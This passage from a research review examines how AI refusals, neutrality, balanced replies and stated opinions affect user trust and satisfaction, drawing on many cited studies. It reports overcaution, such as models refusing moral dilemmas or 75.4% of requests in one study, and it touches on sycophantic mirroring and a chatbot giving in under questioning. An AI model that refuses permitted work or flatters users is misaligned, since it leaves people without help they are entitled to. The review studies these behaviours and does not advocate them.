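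The reason for a refusal affects how people receive it. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on technical grounds, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against an ordinary answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals won 4%.

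Pasch suggests that users see a technical refusal as a limit of the system but can feel judged by an ethical one. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, likewise found that chatbots' refusals tend to open apologetically and then treat the request as a more serious moral matter. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, admitting ignorance mostly affects how able the assistant seems, while refusing on principle affects its apparent benevolence and integrity. Pasch points out that this effect could also be favourable if users see the refusal as a sign of responsibility.

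We can't settle this from the votes, because people who received ethical refusals had asked for different things from those who received technical ones. Pasch also found that users minded ethical refusals less when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example when it involved illegal content. Someone who asks about a broken promise isn't asking for anything improper, so an ethical refusal might annoy them more than these averages suggest, or they might accept that an AI shouldn't decide the matter.

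### Ways of declining

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) did the best-known early experiments on how to word a refusal, published as *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*. They compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting denials. One study covered requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other covered requests its social policies ruled out. The roughly 105 participants across both studies found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

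Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted some of these styles for a larger experiment that also varied the user's motive. They had GPT-4o generate questions that look harmless, each with a harmless and a harmful motive. Human annotators checked that the motives were clear, and the researchers then chose 20 of the questions. For example, a participant might ask how companies prevent network intrusions while imagining that she was either protecting her employer's network or planning to break into one.

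GPT-4o also wrote five replies to each question in advance:

- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that";
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a redirection, which declines but offers related, safer information;
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details;
- a full answer.

Each of the 480 participants, all in the United States, rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Half the participants received full answers when their motive was harmless and some form of refusal when it was harmful. For the other half, it was the other way round. The published estimates imply these averages on seven-point scales:

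| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Ethically appropriate, harmless motive | Ethically appropriate, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Direct refusal had the largest negative effect on every measure, and partial compliance had the smallest. The researchers didn't ask about trust itself. The closest measure was willingness to use the chatbot again, but a person may return to a chatbot for recipes without trusting its judgment.

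To compare the influence of the reply with that of the motive, Zheng and colleagues used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for:

η² = SS(factor) / SS(total).

SS(total) is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the overall average. SS(factor) is the part of that sum due to differences between the groups' averages, for instance between direct refusals and full answers. η² ranges from 0, when the groups have the same average, to 1, when someone's group determines their exact rating. The researchers seem to have used a variant that excludes the other factors' shares from the total, but those shares were too small to make much difference here.

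The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness (η² = 0.219), while the motive accounted for 0.04% (η² = 0.0004). Zheng and colleagues conclude that what models do strongly shapes what people believe models should do. This goes a little beyond the ratings, because participants were rating how appropriate the chatbot's reply was. They answered a separate question about how far it should have complied.

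The figure of 0.0004 also understates the importance of the motive, because its effects on different responses nearly cancel out in the overall average. A harmful motive made direct refusals seem about one point more appropriate, but made full answers and partial compliance seem about 0.3 points less appropriate. Zheng and colleagues write that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals, but the averages implied by their estimates show the opposite for all three explicit kinds of refusal.

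The type of reply still mattered more than the motive. Even when participants had a harmful motive, they rated a full answer as more appropriate than any refusal. This may be because of the questions used. One asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, with the harmful motive of writing a misleading advertisement for a diet product. A full answer to that question does little damage, and a refusal seems odd whoever is asking. The motive might matter much more for questions with dangerous answers. Participants were also only imagining their motives, and someone pretending to be a hacker may not judge a refusal as a hacker would.

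Partial compliance could undermine trust later, because users might feel deceived if they found out that the chatbot had withheld something. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't say anything is missing, yet participants rated it at least as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons. People may therefore not notice the omission in a single exchange. An assistant has less need to hide anything when asked a moral question, since it can openly decline to share an opinion while still discussing the question.

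Ratings of single replies also can't show whether users leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this in logs of real conversations with 15 models. A model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to estimate how a refusal affects the probability that the user sends another message.

Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the probability that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, there was no distinguishable effect.

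Simply comparing refused and answered prompts can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away, because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the reply. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked.

Users who continue a conversation after a refusal do not necessarily trust the assistant. In the GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Many users of the websites that supplied the logs were enthusiasts and testers, who may be more persistent than ordinary users.

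### Refusing for lack of knowledge

An assistant that sometimes admits ignorance might seem more careful when it does answer. If a friend says "I don't know" when she is unsure, you have more reason to believe her other answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people reason this way about an AI.

In one study, 599 people in the United States saw 18 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with an AI's reply. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. Some groups were told only that the AI was unable to answer those questions. Others were also given a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false.

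Occasional refusals did not make the assistant's other answers seem more careful. Participants who saw refusals did not rate those answers as more accurate, or the AI as more confident in them, than participants who saw none did. Four refusals did not make the answers seem less accurate either.

People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusals helped only when they were rare. When the assistant refused twice, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, they raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a reliable difference.

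At the end, participants rated the AI as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, believable and reliable. Neither refusals nor explanations reliably changed the average rating. The exception was among people with a strong need for cognitive closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. They rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the AIs that refused.

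The experiment was a weak test of whether refusals make an AI seem careful. An AI that declines two questions but answers eight others falsely isn't being careful, and participants could partly tell the answers were false. The questions also came in random order, so participants rated some answers before seeing a refusal. Admitting ignorance might increase trust more if nearly all of the AI's other answers were correct.

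The result is even harder to apply to moral questions. Nahar and colleagues skipped polarising topics such as politics and religion, and "I found conflicting information" means something different when the conflict is about values. Someone who hears this about a medicine may expect better studies to resolve the conflict. The laptop's owner already knows that a promise and $100 conflict, so being told so doesn't explain why the assistant won't help him weigh them.

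### Unsafe commands to a robot

In one experiment, people trusted a robot far more when it refused a clearly risky command than when it obeyed. For *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) wrote ten short scenarios in which someone gives a robot such a command. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot either obeys, refuses and expresses concern that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers an alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

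Participants rated their trust in the obedient robot at an average of 2.84 out of 7, compared with 6.11 for the robot that expressed concern and 6.20 for the one that offered an alternative. The sample was only 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, but a gap of more than three points is unlikely to be due to sampling error.

The robot study seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that people preferred full answers even when they had a harmful motive. One difference is that the danger was more obvious in the robot study. It is easy to see why a robot shouldn't lift a crate that it may drop on someone, but harder to see how a list of classic jokes could do harm. This fits Pasch's finding that users object less to refusals of highly sensitive requests.

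The participants also had different roles. Zheng and colleagues' participants imagined wanting the information, so a refusal frustrated them. Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants read about someone else's command and lost nothing if the robot refused. An onlooker may admire a refusal that would annoy the person being refused. The two teams also measured different things, and a supervisor who wanted the crate moved might be dissatisfied with the robot but still trust it more.

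Kuzmenko and Shvai did not test a plain refusal. The trust ratings therefore show that people prefer a considerate refusal to dangerous obedience, but not how much they would trust a robot that just said no.

### Refusals of moral questions

Models sometimes decline to answer moral dilemmas. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the switch and footbridge dilemmas to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini, 1,000 times each. They asked for only a "yes" or "no" and the number of people who would die. They counted a reply as evasive if it avoided a clear answer, for example by discussing how complex ethical choices are, and as a refusal if it just said something like "I'm afraid I cannot help with this."

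| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o gave no clear answer to the switch dilemma 28% of the time, nearly always because it evaded the question. The newer o1-mini almost always answered that dilemma but refused to answer the footbridge dilemma a third of the time.

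Pfeffer and colleagues think the refusals most likely came from restrictions on violent content. If so, o1-mini treated a philosophical question about pushing someone as a harmful request. A user who sees only "I cannot help with this" can't tell whether the assistant classed the question as dangerous or as too contested to answer. Evasive replies are easier to interpret, and the researchers note that such replies may be appropriate if they acknowledge real ambiguity.

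Refusals seem rarer in more recent tests, though the questions differ. In Huang's experiments, 4.3% of the main trials counted as refusals, overwhelmingly on two veterinary dilemmas. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was an exception. In 118 of its 121 flagged replies, it discussed the dilemma but declined to answer a moral question on a numerical scale, most often when the question was about assisted suicide. Users would probably not see this objection to the format as a refusal to help.

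*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often nine models failed to give a usable answer when they had to choose between two options in a dilemma. When asked directly, the rate was 17% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.4% for Gemma 2 9B, both small models from 2024, and at most 0.2% for the other seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because these tests force a choice, they don't show how often an assistant evades a moral question in ordinary conversation, where it can answer at any length.

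Models refuse much more often when the user wants help to act on a moral judgment. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. They engaged with the reasons against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but generally still declined to help. A user might well find an assistant inconsistent if it grants that a rule is unjust and then refuses to help the user get round it. An AI judge classified the replies, so the results don't show how users would react.

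No experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an assistant declines a morally contested question and then measured how much people trust it. The closest evidence comes from studies of refusals involving factual questions, requests that someone could misuse, and dangerous commands to robots. It is fairly good evidence that people would dislike a bare refusal, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to one that explained why the assistant was leaving the decision to them.

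A refusal could raise or lower trust in an assistant. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines making moral decisions, and people who share that view might think better of an assistant that declines to make one. But someone who asks about a quarrel or a betrayal may want support as well as a verdict. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline requests, cites research on mental health support in which users experienced refusals as part of a relationship rather than as isolated safety events. A person who has just confided in a chatbot might take a refusal as a rejection.

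An assistant that refuses to answer a moral question prevents moral deference on that question, because it gives the user no verdict to adopt. But a bare refusal also gives the user no reasons to think about, so it would not by itself provide the understanding that Hills values. It might not make the user more cautious about the assistant's later advice either. Landes and colleagues' participants moved towards AdviceAI's sensible advice even after it had given them absurd answers, so an assistant that lost some trust by refusing one moral question could still influence the user's judgment on the next.

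## When neutrality and balance make an AI seem fair

An assistant can discuss a moral question at length without giving a verdict. Many people would call this neutral, but they also use the word in other senses, and an AI can be neutral in one sense but not another. Suppose someone asks whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients end their lives.

### Four meanings of neutrality

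In the narrow sense, neutrality means giving no view of one's own. An assistant that never says whether assisted dying is right or wrong is neutral in this sense, but it can still push the reader towards a conclusion, for instance by describing only the risk that relatives will pressure patients.

Balance means presenting the main sides fairly. A balanced reply about assisted dying would cover the patient's freedom to choose and the relief of suffering, as well as the risk that patients will be pressured and the view that doctors should never kill. Giving each side the same number of words isn't enough, because a reply can match a strong argument with a weak one. A columnist can still be balanced if she sets out both cases well and then says which she finds more convincing.

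Symmetry means treating mirror-image requests alike. If one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of assisted dying and another asks for one against it, an assistant can be symmetrical by writing two equally good essays, even though each is one-sided, or by refusing both requests.

Perceived neutrality depends on the readers. A reply about assisted dying, for example, is perceived as neutral if supporters and opponents both find it free of slant. A carefully balanced reply may still seem slanted to readers who think the other side doesn't deserve a hearing. A reply that leaves out something important may also seem neutral if neither side notices.

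### Whether complete neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue on several separate grounds that no AI can be fully neutral, but they also argue that developers can approximate neutrality.

One objection is that neutrality itself rests on values. Someone who gives both sides of the assisted dying debate a hearing affirms tolerance and civility, which not everyone accepts. This is true, but most supporters and opponents of assisted dying accept that the other side may speak, so a reply can rely on tolerance without favouring either side. Fisher and colleagues concede that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them.

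They also argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too. For example, a law that allows assisted dying only in the last six months of life is a compromise that campaigners on both sides may reject. This is a good objection to an assistant that recommends the compromise, but it has less force against one that describes it along with the other options and recommends none.

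The argument about inaction is harder to answer. According to Fisher and colleagues, taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Where assisted dying is illegal, an assistant that withholds its opinion does nothing to challenge the ban. One could reply that failing to help a side is different from favouring it, since a judge who declines to comment on a bill isn't campaigning for the existing law. That reply works only if neutrality depends on what someone says or intends rather than on the consequences.

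Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can confirm that an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its motives are hidden. But an act could be neutral even if nobody can confirm it. Their technical argument is that biased training data and biased human raters produce biased models, and that a model whose replies vary at random may give a slanted reply even if it is neutral on average. This doesn't show that neutrality is impossible either, and they describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research problem.

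Together, these arguments make a good case that no reply can be neutral in every sense at once, but they are less convincing as arguments against neutrality in any single sense. For example, they don't rule out an assistant that writes equally good essays for and against assisted dying.

Fisher and colleagues build on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways of getting closer to it. In a single reply, an AI can refuse to answer, avoid the question by giving related information, present all the reasonable views, or label its own bias. Across all its replies, it can treat every user the same, mirror each user's views, or come with a public account of its biases. The eighth option is a market of many AIs that lean in different directions.

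Each approach has a drawback. Refusing to answer frustrates users, for example, and presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable. Some approaches also conflict, since an AI can't both give everyone the same answer and mirror each user. Mirroring looks much like sycophancy, and Fisher and colleagues accept that it may reinforce people's biases.

If there is no neutral point, it is also unclear what these techniques approximate. Perhaps the best answer is that people can recognise particular kinds of favouritism, such as leaving out one side's main argument, and correct them without knowing what perfect neutrality would look like.

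An AI can also present two sides where it should not. Fisher and colleagues asked several models from 2024 and early 2025 about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. On ordinary political questions, where the researchers wanted balance, GPT-4o gave a range of viewpoints 99.3% of the time. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the replies. They chose which type of reply was desirable, so the figures partly reflect their view of which questions are open.

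### How slanted people find AI models

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users judge slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies and showed Americans the answers in pairs, without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. The average perceived slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable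 from zero.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

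Across the models, prompting for neutrality made answers seem less slanted and better. Users were more likely to trust the neutral answers and to say they would consider using the model that wrote them, though this interest rose only modestly among Republicans. The neutral answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", so users may have responded partly to a cautious tone and not only to a fairer choice of arguments.

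In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall analysed a later round of the research, covering models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had scored as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans don't seem to want an AI that echoes their politics. But people may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it, just as users in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in most of the models. But agreement could still make the preference for neutral answers look larger than it is.

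### Approval from both sides

To avoid this problem, researchers can decide in advance which answers are one-sided. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, did so with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. They took questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to highly charged, and collected five models' normal replies. They also had GPT-5.4 write a reply arguing for each side and a balanced reply, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Participants stated their position on an issue, then rated one reply without knowing which model had written it.

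Stray and colleagues define a neutral reply by how both sides receive it. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the two sides' average approval of a reply *y*, from 0 to 1. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no other reply would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral reply is then

*y*\* = the reply on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

The table shows average approval over all 20 issues, where 0.75 corresponds to "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

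| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, normal reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The normal reply from Grok, xAI's model, shows why the frontier matters. The approval gap between the two sides was only 0.01, the same as for the balanced reply, but both sides liked the balanced reply better. If equal approval were enough, a reply that everyone hated would also count as neutral. When Stray and colleagues applied their definition to each issue separately, the balanced reply was the neutral one on 60% of issues, and no other type of reply was neutral on more than 15%.

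People on each side approved of a balanced reply slightly less than one that argued their own side, by about 0.06 points. Their fairness ratings fell even less, by 2% or less on average. This small drop is only partly reassuring, because people found a reply that argued only their own side at least as fair as one that included the other side.

Balance lowered approval much more on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced reply was 26% lower than their approval of a reply that argued their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people's disapproval of including the other side. A participant who read a balanced reply on school vouchers, which pay for private schooling with tax money, objected that "There are not two sides of this coin". Assisted dying was not among the 20 issues. If it resembles abortion, where one side also believes the act is killing,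 balance may reduce approval by more than the average for those issues.

Participants rated replies to other people's questions. Someone who has just asked about a dying parent may want more than a reply that gives each side a paragraph. Approval was also lower when the question was charged, and a question may be charged when the user has a personal stake in it.

Smaller studies of chatbots built to be balanced also found that most users saw them that way. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that compares political parties for voters. Of its respondents, 9.9% thought the chatbot presented some parties somewhat more positively, and 1.6% thought it strongly favoured some. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* describes a news chatbot that seemed balanced even to people who distrust mainstream media. But this chatbot presented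 mainstream and alternative views of climate change side by side, and its designers warn that this could make fringe claims look as credible as the scientific consensus.

### People who stay out of it

Research on people gives a more negative picture of neutrality. In *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires*, Silver and Shaw (2022) report eleven experiments (4,383 participants) about people who decline to take sides. They propose that observers ask themselves why someone would stay neutral. If a woman's colleagues all support gun control and she agrees with them, she has good reason to say so, so her silence suggests that she disagrees and is hiding it.

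In one experiment, 301 people read about a public figure who called an issue "very complex" and wouldn't take a side. Readers tended to infer that the figure disagreed with the audience. On a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative), they placed the figure's real views at +1.11 on average when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative.

A speaker who declines to take a side can seem less trustworthy than one who openly disagrees. In one experiment, participants rated a businessman's sincerity, honesty and trustworthiness at an average of 3.48 out of 7 when he said he couldn't take a side, and 5.39 when he openly disagreed with his audience. Among participants who shared the audience's view, and so might have been offended by his disagreement, the ratings were 3.25 and 5.01.

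Silver and Shaw also tested whether the distrust affects choices about money. Participants stated a view on gun ownership, then chose a partner for a game in which each player could gain or lose by relying on the other. Most (61.2%) chose a partner who had stated the opposite view over one who had declined to take a side. In a version where participants couldn't choose their partner, though, they cooperated about equally often with partners who held the opposite view (72.7%) and with those who took no side (70.5%).

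Giving a reason helped. In the next experiment, 548 people imagined meeting someone new who was asked about gun control among friends.

| What the new acquaintance said | Trust (1–7) | Seemed informed (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the group | 5.29 | 4.19 |
| Would rather not take sides | 4.46 | 4.33 |
| The same, and tries not to discuss politics with friends | 4.80 | 4.10 |
| The same, and sees good arguments on both sides | 4.97 | 4.69 |
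| The same, and doesn't know enough | 5.04 | 2.79 |

Claiming ignorance restored most of the trust but made the person seem uninformed. Saying both sides had merit restored somewhat less trust but made the person seem better informed than someone who openly disagreed.

Two more experiments support the idea that people dislike concealment rather than neutrality itself. Participants trusted a judge who called himself neutral less if he was seeking re-election (3.19), and so had more reason to hide an unpopular view, than if he was about to retire (3.86). They also read about a politician who wouldn't take a side on border security. Her trust rating was 3.04, but it rose to 5.02 among participants who learned that she had privately told her husband she had always been neutral. The rating for open disagreement was similar, at 5.21.

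Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles found a similar penalty in another 11 studies. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports that participants judged a colleague who claimed to be neutral on immigration as harshly as one who disagreed with them. But according to the Rotman School of Management's account of the research, participants rated people who opted out of a conversation as morally on par with people who shared their opinion. This seems to conflict with Silver and Shaw's results, in which even someone who avoided politics on principle lost some trust. The measures differ, though, and a person can seem moral and still seem to be hiding something.

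### Whether people suspect a machine of hiding its views

People would distrust a chatbot that declines to take a side in the same way only if they believed it had an opinion and a reason to hide it. Both are less obvious for a chatbot than for a politician. People attribute little mind to AI systems, so they may find it easier to believe a chatbot that says it has no personal view on assisted dying than a person who says the same. The chatbot would then resemble the politician whose neutrality was real, and it should lose little trust.

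However, the company that runs the chatbot has customers on both sides. Users who consider this may see a motive like that of the judge who wanted to be re-elected. They may also have heard that most models lean left. A conservative user who believes this could take "I don't have an opinion" as a sign that the chatbot disagrees with her.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had been told it was biased against their party. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, by contrast, AdviceAI's earlier absurd answers did not reliably make it less persuasive. People may discount an advisor more when they suspect it of working against them than when they think it incompetent, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

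The closest tests of neutrality in AI show little sign of the penalty Silver and Shaw found. In Stray and colleagues' study, people approved of balanced replies far more than of replies that argued against their views, and approval was strongly correlated with trust in the AI. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that users tended to lose trust in a chatbot that always opposed them.

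But these studies tested balanced replies, whereas Silver and Shaw studied people who wouldn't give an opinion. A balanced reply gives the reader something useful and doesn't suggest that the AI is hiding a view. To test whether users suspect concealment, researchers could have them ask a chatbot what it thinks about assisted dying. The chatbot would tell some users that it has no view, tell others that it has one but prefers not to share it, and openly disagree with the rest. The researchers would then ask each user what they think the chatbot really believes. If supporters of assisted dying guess that a chatbot that gave no opinion opposes it, and opponents guess that it supports it, people are interpreting a chatbot's silence as they would a person's.

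### What developers ask for and test

Developers' policies combine several meanings of neutrality. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view by default and to describe the significant views on contested questions fairly. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced information and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one.

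That last option is more honest than denying any view, but by Silver and Shaw's account it is also the riskiest, because users learn that Claude has an opinion and are left to guess what it is. Claude might reduce their suspicion by explaining why it keeps its view to itself. Giving a reason helped the new acquaintance, although "I try not to discuss politics with friends" was the least effective of the three reasons.

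A July 2025 US executive order on AI for the federal government gives another definition of neutrality, based on what developers do. Under this definition, developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model could meet this standard and still lean to one side because of its training data.

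In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias. OpenAI's test uses questions that range from neutral to highly charged and checks the replies for five problems: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, and refusing without good reason. Anthropic's test mainly measures symmetry. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives and compares the quality and engagement of the replies. It also records whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

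In both tests, the company's own models grade the replies. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that a model may miss biases it shares, and reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings. The public may also distrust a company that evaluates its own models. Stray and colleagues object that developers' tests are proprietary, define terms such as "balance" poorly, and cover only a single liberal–conservative divide. The complaint that the tests are proprietary seems too broad, since Anthropic released the code for its test. The complaint about the single divide is more serious for moral questions. In their data, opinions on the death penalty were almost unrelated to that divide, so a test for party bias could miss a slant on that question.

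User ratings, in turn, can miss uneven treatment, because a reader who gets a good essay in favour of assisted dying can't know that the same model would have written a half-hearted one against it. Anthropic's test can detect this by comparing the two essays. An automated test can also cover thousands of requests each time a company changes a model, while Hall says surveys on the scale of the slant research are too expensive to run regularly. But only people can say whether a reply seems fair to them, so a model could do well on symmetry and still seem biased to most readers.

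Neither approach directly measures whether a model changes people's minds. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six LLMs, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The average shifts resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue with each other and question experts. Unlike the polls, the chats did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

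Hewitt and colleagues treat the resemblance as a sign that the influence may be legitimate, because people who disagree about policy can still agree on a fair way of discussing it. The resemblance is only indirect evidence, since two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Still, an AI that never changed anyone's mind would be a poor ideal because, as Stray and colleagues point out, it would have to hide the facts most likely to make a difference. A balanced reply might explain how a country with legal assisted dying protects patients from pressure. If a reader changed her mind as a result, that would not make the reply biased.

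## Stating a view, conceding a point and keeping the conversation going

An assistant takes a stance when it states a position on a contested question as its own or argues for one. If it says the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die, a user may object that relatives could pressure the patient. The assistant can then hold its position, abandon it, or concede the point and keep the rest of its view. Its response may affect how much the user trusts it and whether the user wants to keep thinking about the question.

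Researchers have measured willingness to go on reasoning by asking people whether they would use the chatbot again, counting the messages they send, asking whether a conversation made them rethink, or looking for signs of interest in the other side's case. These measures can give different results. People who enjoy agreement may plan to return without having reconsidered anything. Sending many messages may only mean that someone is defending what she already thought, and in Kireyev's logs, most messages after a refusal by GPT-3.5-turbo only repeated or escalated the request. Reports of rethinking are also unreliable, since most of Krügel and colleagues' participants denied that the advice had influenced them. Interest in the other side is probably the best sign of an open mind, but researchers have measured it least.

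### A chatbot that always disagrees

Song and colleagues had 83 students each talk with one of three chatbots based on GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The balanced chatbot answered each argument with one point for it and one against. The reinforcing chatbot agreed and added a supporting argument, and the opposing chatbot disagreed and argued the other side. After five to ten rounds, participants discussed the same question with a person by text.

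| Chatbot | Participants | Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | Changed their opinion after the chat | Rounds with the person in which they expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 | 31% | 39% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 5.17 | 33% | 49% |
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 | 59% | 31% |

Participants trusted the opposing chatbot reliably less than the balanced or reinforcing chatbot, and their trust in those two did not differ reliably. The questionnaire included items on whether the advice seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda, which may have exaggerated the opposing chatbot's disadvantage. But the reinforcing chatbot was just as one-sided and lost little or no trust for it.

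People changed their opinion most often after talking to the least trusted chatbot. The difference was statistically significant compared with the balanced chatbot but narrowly missed significance compared with the reinforcing one, although the researchers' summary calls the second difference significant. "Changing" included moving from a definite answer to "I am not sure", and a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with them also changed, so the measure probably reflects some indecision as well as persuasion.

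Three of the 27 participants found the opposing chatbot pushy or rigid. Two others said that it had changed its opinion, and one of them thought it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". Song and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the chatbot's instructions to oppose whatever the participant said, which made it switch sides whenever a participant agreed with it. That explanation doesn't fit the quoted complaint, in which the chatbot gave in to the participant. GPT-3.5 may have failed to follow its instructions. In either case, the chatbot was a poor model of an advisor with a firm view, because it had no view of its own.

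In the later discussion, a research assistant used scripted arguments to disagree with every participant, then gradually moved towards a consensus. Participants who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with the research assistant more often than those who had talked to the opposing one. That was the only reliable difference between any two groups. Open disagreement was rare in all three, at 11% to 14% of rounds. The statistical test treated 502 rounds as independent, but they came from only 83 people, so a few very agreeable participants could account for much of the difference.

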